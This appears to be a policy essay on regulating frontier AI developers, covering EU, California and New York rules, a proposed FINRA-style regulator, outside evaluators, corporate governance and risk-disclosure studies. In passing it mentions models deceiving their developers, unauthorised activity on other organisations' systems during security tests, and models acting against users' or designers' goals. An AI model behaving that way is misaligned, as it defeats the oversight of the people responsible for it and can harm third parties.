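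- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, from attack.

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough, but a code of practice gives some detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter must submit a report on each model before release and decide who inside the company oversees its risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists two exceptions, for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply and for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal, because few organisations can test a frontier model properly.

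The code is voluntary. A developer that refuses to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, must show the European Commission that it complies in some other way. The AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company looks for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company largely decides the content but must follow what it has written. Alder, the invented leading developer, would break the law if it promised ten safety tests and ran eight, but would comply if it promised only six and ran them all.

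When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This makes it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by never releasing its most dangerous system, although the public does not see these summaries.

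New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same frameworks and release reports as California's law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives it 15 days. Both states allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended act, also bars a large developer from running a frontier model in the state until it files a statement naming its main owners. The companies pay for the new state office that will oversee them, and this office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

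Both states define a serious incident narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a model only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. The unauthorised activity on other organisations' systems during recent security tests would probably not count either, unless it injured someone or the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Officials would learn more if developers had to report near misses, as airlines and nuclear operators already must.

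| Rules for | Before launch | Time to report a serious incident | Outside check | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI in the EU | Test the model and reduce its risks | "Without undue delay" | Independent evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Recall of the model; a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Frontier AI in California | Publish a framework and a report on the model | 15 days | Optional, but the company must say whether it used one | $1 million per violation |
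| Frontier AI in New York, from 2027 | The same, plus a statement of ownership | 72 hours | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Large US banks | Get a licence to open, but not for each product | 36 hours for a major computer incident | Government examiners, often based at the bank | Limits on growth, removal of directors, closure |
| US drug makers | Get approval for each drug | 15 days for a serious and unexpected side effect | Officials review trials and inspect factories | Withdrawal of approval, prosecution |

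A bank or a drug maker needs an official's approval for some important decisions, while an American AI developer mainly has to explain its decisions. After Wells Fargo staff opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, the Federal Reserve stopped the bank from growing for seven years. Neither state's AI law gives an official that kind of power over Alder.

The fines are also small. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine, by contrast, would be about $2 billion for a company of that size, enough to make directors take notice.

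### A regulator modelled on FINRA

The federal government has stopped AI models without a special law. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its model Fable 5 after its release. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal talks, and Thomas thinks neither side wants to keep improvising.

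Thomas's alternative, proposed in April 2026, is a private body for AI modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American stockbrokers have to belong to FINRA, which writes their rules, inspects them and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can change its rules. Google adopted Thomas's idea in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued for it in July. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing.

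Google has proposed that companies submit models up to 30 days before release so testers could check them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to do so to sell in the United States.

Thomas would also test models that a company uses only internally. Suppose Alder's new model failed a test of whether it could help a novice grow a pathogen. Alder could add safeguards and retake the test. If it disputed the result, it could seek a settlement, then appeal to the body's board, the government supervisor and finally a federal court.

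A fee on AI computing would pay for all this, so that no single developer controlled the budget. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing (an invented figure), a fee of 0.1% would raise $200 million, enough to hire 200 engineers at the $1 million a year that Thomas considers a realistic salary. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same money and freedom to hire, but points out that it never has.

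Critics worry mainly about independence. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the plan to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, and Thomas would also give independent members a majority. But a new independent member would need the support of most industry members and most independent ones, so three of the five industry members could block anyone the companies thought too strict. Thomas wants members whom the industry respects, but a right to object publicly would serve that purpose without giving companies a veto over their own overseers.

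The Council on Foreign Relations suggests using only money from outside the industry to fund the people who define "safe", while letting the companies pay for shared testing tools. This division is sensible because a company could gain much more by paying the people who decide what counts as a pass than by paying for the computers that run the test.

National security is a harder problem, and FINRA offers no model for it because inspecting stockbrokers does not produce military secrets. A test of an AI model might produce a working method of shutting down a power grid. The body would also have early access to every leading American model, so foreign spies would try hard to infiltrate it. If intelligence agencies took control of the body to protect its secrets, the public could not tell whether it was doing its job, but if it kept them out, it might miss dangers that only they can recognise.

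Members could also write rules that suited them and shut out new rivals, much as established airlines once kept out newcomers by disputing their applications. Thomas would therefore let the government supervisor decide which companies must join. The supervisor could write a rule itself if the members failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline.

### The White House Accord and Anthropic's bill

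The White House has begun with voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make staff follow its rules, are due by 31 January 2027.

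The companies therefore have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due. Without a standard, an auditor can check only whether a company does what it promised, which is roughly what California already requires. A company that missed a deadline would be breaking a promise to the president, but it would not be violating any law.

Anthropic wants Congress to pass a federal law, but its draft disappointed many safety advocates. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Critics called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.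 Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

Drug law requires the manufacturer to show that a medicine is safe, but the court test would put the burden of proof on officials. They would struggle to prove that a disaster was imminent from a model that nobody outside the company had used. However, a judge could protect a developer from officials who blocked a model for political reasons. That danger has grown because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. A better compromise might let officials delay a release for a few weeks on reasonable suspicion and require a court's approval for a longer delay.

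### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest outside scrutiny of frontier AI companies today comes from people the companies have invited in. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

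OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay of a few weeks does little harm if it gives OpenAI time to fix a security hole, but it could make a warning useless if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

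These evaluators can tell the public more than bank examiners can, because examiners' reports are secret. But no law obliges an AI company to keep its evaluators, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away. The evaluators also depend on employees willing to speak to them. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for what the company called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

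Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the firings, but the dispute reveals a gap in California's whistleblower rules. SB 53 protects safety staff who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues with the power to act of a serious danger, but it does not mention outside evaluators. Legislators could extend the protection to employees who speak to an approved evaluator, which would place almost no burden on a company with nothing to hide.

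### What directors owe under Delaware law

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware. A Delaware director owes the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which means making informed decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which means not putting other interests ahead of theirs. Judges rarely second-guess a decision that meets both duties. If Alder's directors delayed a model for three months at a cost of $500 million, and shareholders sued, a judge would ask whether the directors had studied the matter and had no conflict of interest, not whether the delay was wise.

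Directors of an ordinary company can spend heavily on safety if they can connect it to the company's long-term success, but they cannot openly put the public ahead of shareholders. In 2010, a Delaware judge ruled against directors of the classified-advertising site Craigslist who had tried to put its public-service culture ahead of shareholders' interests.

Delaware law requires boards to watch for serious dangers. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Four years later, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's board that never discussed safety tests could face a similar suit. But any damages would go to the company, not to the people it had hurt.

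A public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. This form removes the problem in the Craigslist case because directors can openly accept lower profits for the public's sake, but it does little to make them do so. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A hospital harmed by Alder's model could not sue over how the directors had weighed its interests.

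*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that scholars doubt this form can hold directors to account. Some consider it nearly redundant because directors of ordinary companies already have so much freedom.

Anthropic has added another safeguard, a trust that can elect three of the company's five directors under the terms the chapter describes. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. But the trust's terms are not public, and according to Anthropic's lawyers, only the company and large, long-standing shareholders can enforce them. Shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for letting a dangerous but profitable project go ahead, though they might sue if trustees hurt profits.

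OpenAI's structure gives public officials more of a role. Its business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under a non-profit foundation that appoints the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions, including that directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide questions of safety. An attorney general has no shares to protect, so this is a stronger safeguard than a shareholder's right to sue. (The public directors in the Sanders bill would go further still.)

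### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social aims under market pressure. Suppose a woman owns 100 shares, worth $10 each, in a chemical company with 10 million shares. A bidder who plans to save money by dumping waste in a river offers $12 a share. She would gladly give up the extra $200 to keep the river clean, but her 100 shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she sells. Enough others do the same for the bidder to win. Directors who foresee this may start dumping waste themselves to keep the share price high.

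OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent such drift by limiting their shareholders' power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Both companies gave employees and suppliers of computing power shares or rights to future profits. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any investor does and can also cripple the company by leaving.

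In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board did not answer to shareholders, so on paper it was as independent as a board can be. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered them all jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left. Employees had a lot to lose. A sale of their shares, completed three months later, valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

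The chapter's explanation of the employees' motives is admittedly speculative. They may have liked Altman, or resented a board that hardly explained itself. But the episode shows that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little practical effect if the staff can move to a rival the next day.

The chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety targets, but shares usually pay out after about three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. It also considers paying staff and suppliers in cash, borrowed from lenders whose loans would turn into shares if the company abandoned its mission, but it would be difficult to find enough lenders who care about the mission to fund data centres. The chapter concludes that if citizens think AI is a serious threat, they should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

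### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is a good test of the theory because it was founded around safety. In 2023 it promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world would be no safer.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to the Center's newsletter. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers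 included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI development to go faster.

A statement with many signatures is evidence of distrust, not of how dangerous a company is. The February decision is harder to dismiss, because drift would look much like a company giving up an expensive promise as competition grows and its shares become more valuable. But a company that cared only about safety might have done the same if it believed its own argument about rivals. Nobody has shown that employees or suppliers forced the change. Anthropic has also accepted some costs since then, such as withholding its strongest cyber model and, by its own account, delaying a later model's training.

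Anthropic's promise to pause is weak whatever the company's motives, because a company has most reason to withdraw such a promise when pausing is expensive, which is also when the promise matters most. California's law would not prevent such a withdrawal, because a developer can weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A binding rule for all the leading developers would answer Anthropic's objection, since no company would have to pause alone.

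### The view that these are ordinary companies

The Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies* argues that executives' good intentions make no difference. When profit conflicts with a company's principles, "profit will win every time", because investors have supplied enormous sums, expect high returns and will remove any chief executive who is too cautious. The column does not present this as a flaw, since the pursuit of profit has made people free and prosperous. It concludes that companies pay for the harm they do to others only when forced to, so citizens have to write the rules.

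"Every time" is too strong, as the withheld cyber model suggests. Investors also cannot easily sack Anthropic's chief executive while a trust can choose most of the board. But they can refuse to invest more, and a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars a year for computing cannot ignore them for long. The column is therefore right about the direction of investor pressure, though it exaggerates the strength.

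Even if AI companies are ordinary companies, ordinary law may not be enough for them. The column calls for different rules for different harms and suggests that lawmakers look at how the law treats explosives. It recommends relying more on liability than on duties to warn people, because liability puts investors' money at risk. But liability would do little to prevent a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

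### Does harm to outsiders reach investors?

If profit guides these companies, harm to outsiders will change their behaviour mainly when it threatens profit. Company filings offer a way to check how often it does, because American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. If harm to outsiders regularly cost a company money through lawsuits, fines or lost sales, its filings should mention that harm.

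In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in them. They used AI models to sort both into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the models' work. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after.

In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Disclosure depended heavily on who was harmed. Companies disclosed the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by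 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed the type of risk involved in the chatbot incident in its filings, but not the type involved in the news sites' loss of traffic.

One possible explanation is that companies that disclose few risks happen to cause more harm to society. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly swapped the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year. If chance explained the gap, companies would have disclosed 29% of the harms to society in advance, but they disclosed 1%.

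Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But for harms to society since 2024, the share was still 96%. Companies also rarely admit that a risk has become real, and they reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined everything large companies publish about AI, not just their securities filings. They searched 539 documents from the world's 100 most valuable listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900 for the same 24 risks. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. They estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, give or take about eight percentage points.

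Companies said little about the risks that worried experts most. Eleven of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged that a model might act against its users' or designers' goals. None of the top 100 mentioned the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, or the danger that competition will lead developers to neglect safety. A panel of 272 experts had put both among the most severe risks.

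Neither study covers OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither company's shares were publicly traded. Allmendinger and colleagues note that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company whose filings they studied except Alphabet. Also, a company that doesn't mention a risk may still be managing it, and one that names a risk may do nothing about it.

Even so, the studies are good evidence that harm to outsiders affects investors mainly when somebody can make the company pay. A customer hurt by a faulty product can sue, but a country whose newspapers lose their readers usually cannot, and no single citizen has lost enough to try. The problem is worse with larger companies. If a harm costs a company $100 million, that is 10% of annual revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue, and investors will certainly hear about it. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, it is 0.1% and may not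 count as material.

When Anthropic sells shares to the public, as it is preparing to do, it will have to disclose its risks in the same way. Its new shareholders will learn a lot about threats to its revenue and probably much less about its effects on everyone else. A law could require companies to report serious harm they cause to outsiders, even when the harm costs them nothing, as European sustainability reporting rules already do for pollution and working conditions. Such reports can change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8%, compared with similar European companies, after the government made them publish the figures. But carbon dioxide is much easier to count than damage to a country's newspapers, so legislators would first have to decide what AI companies should measure.
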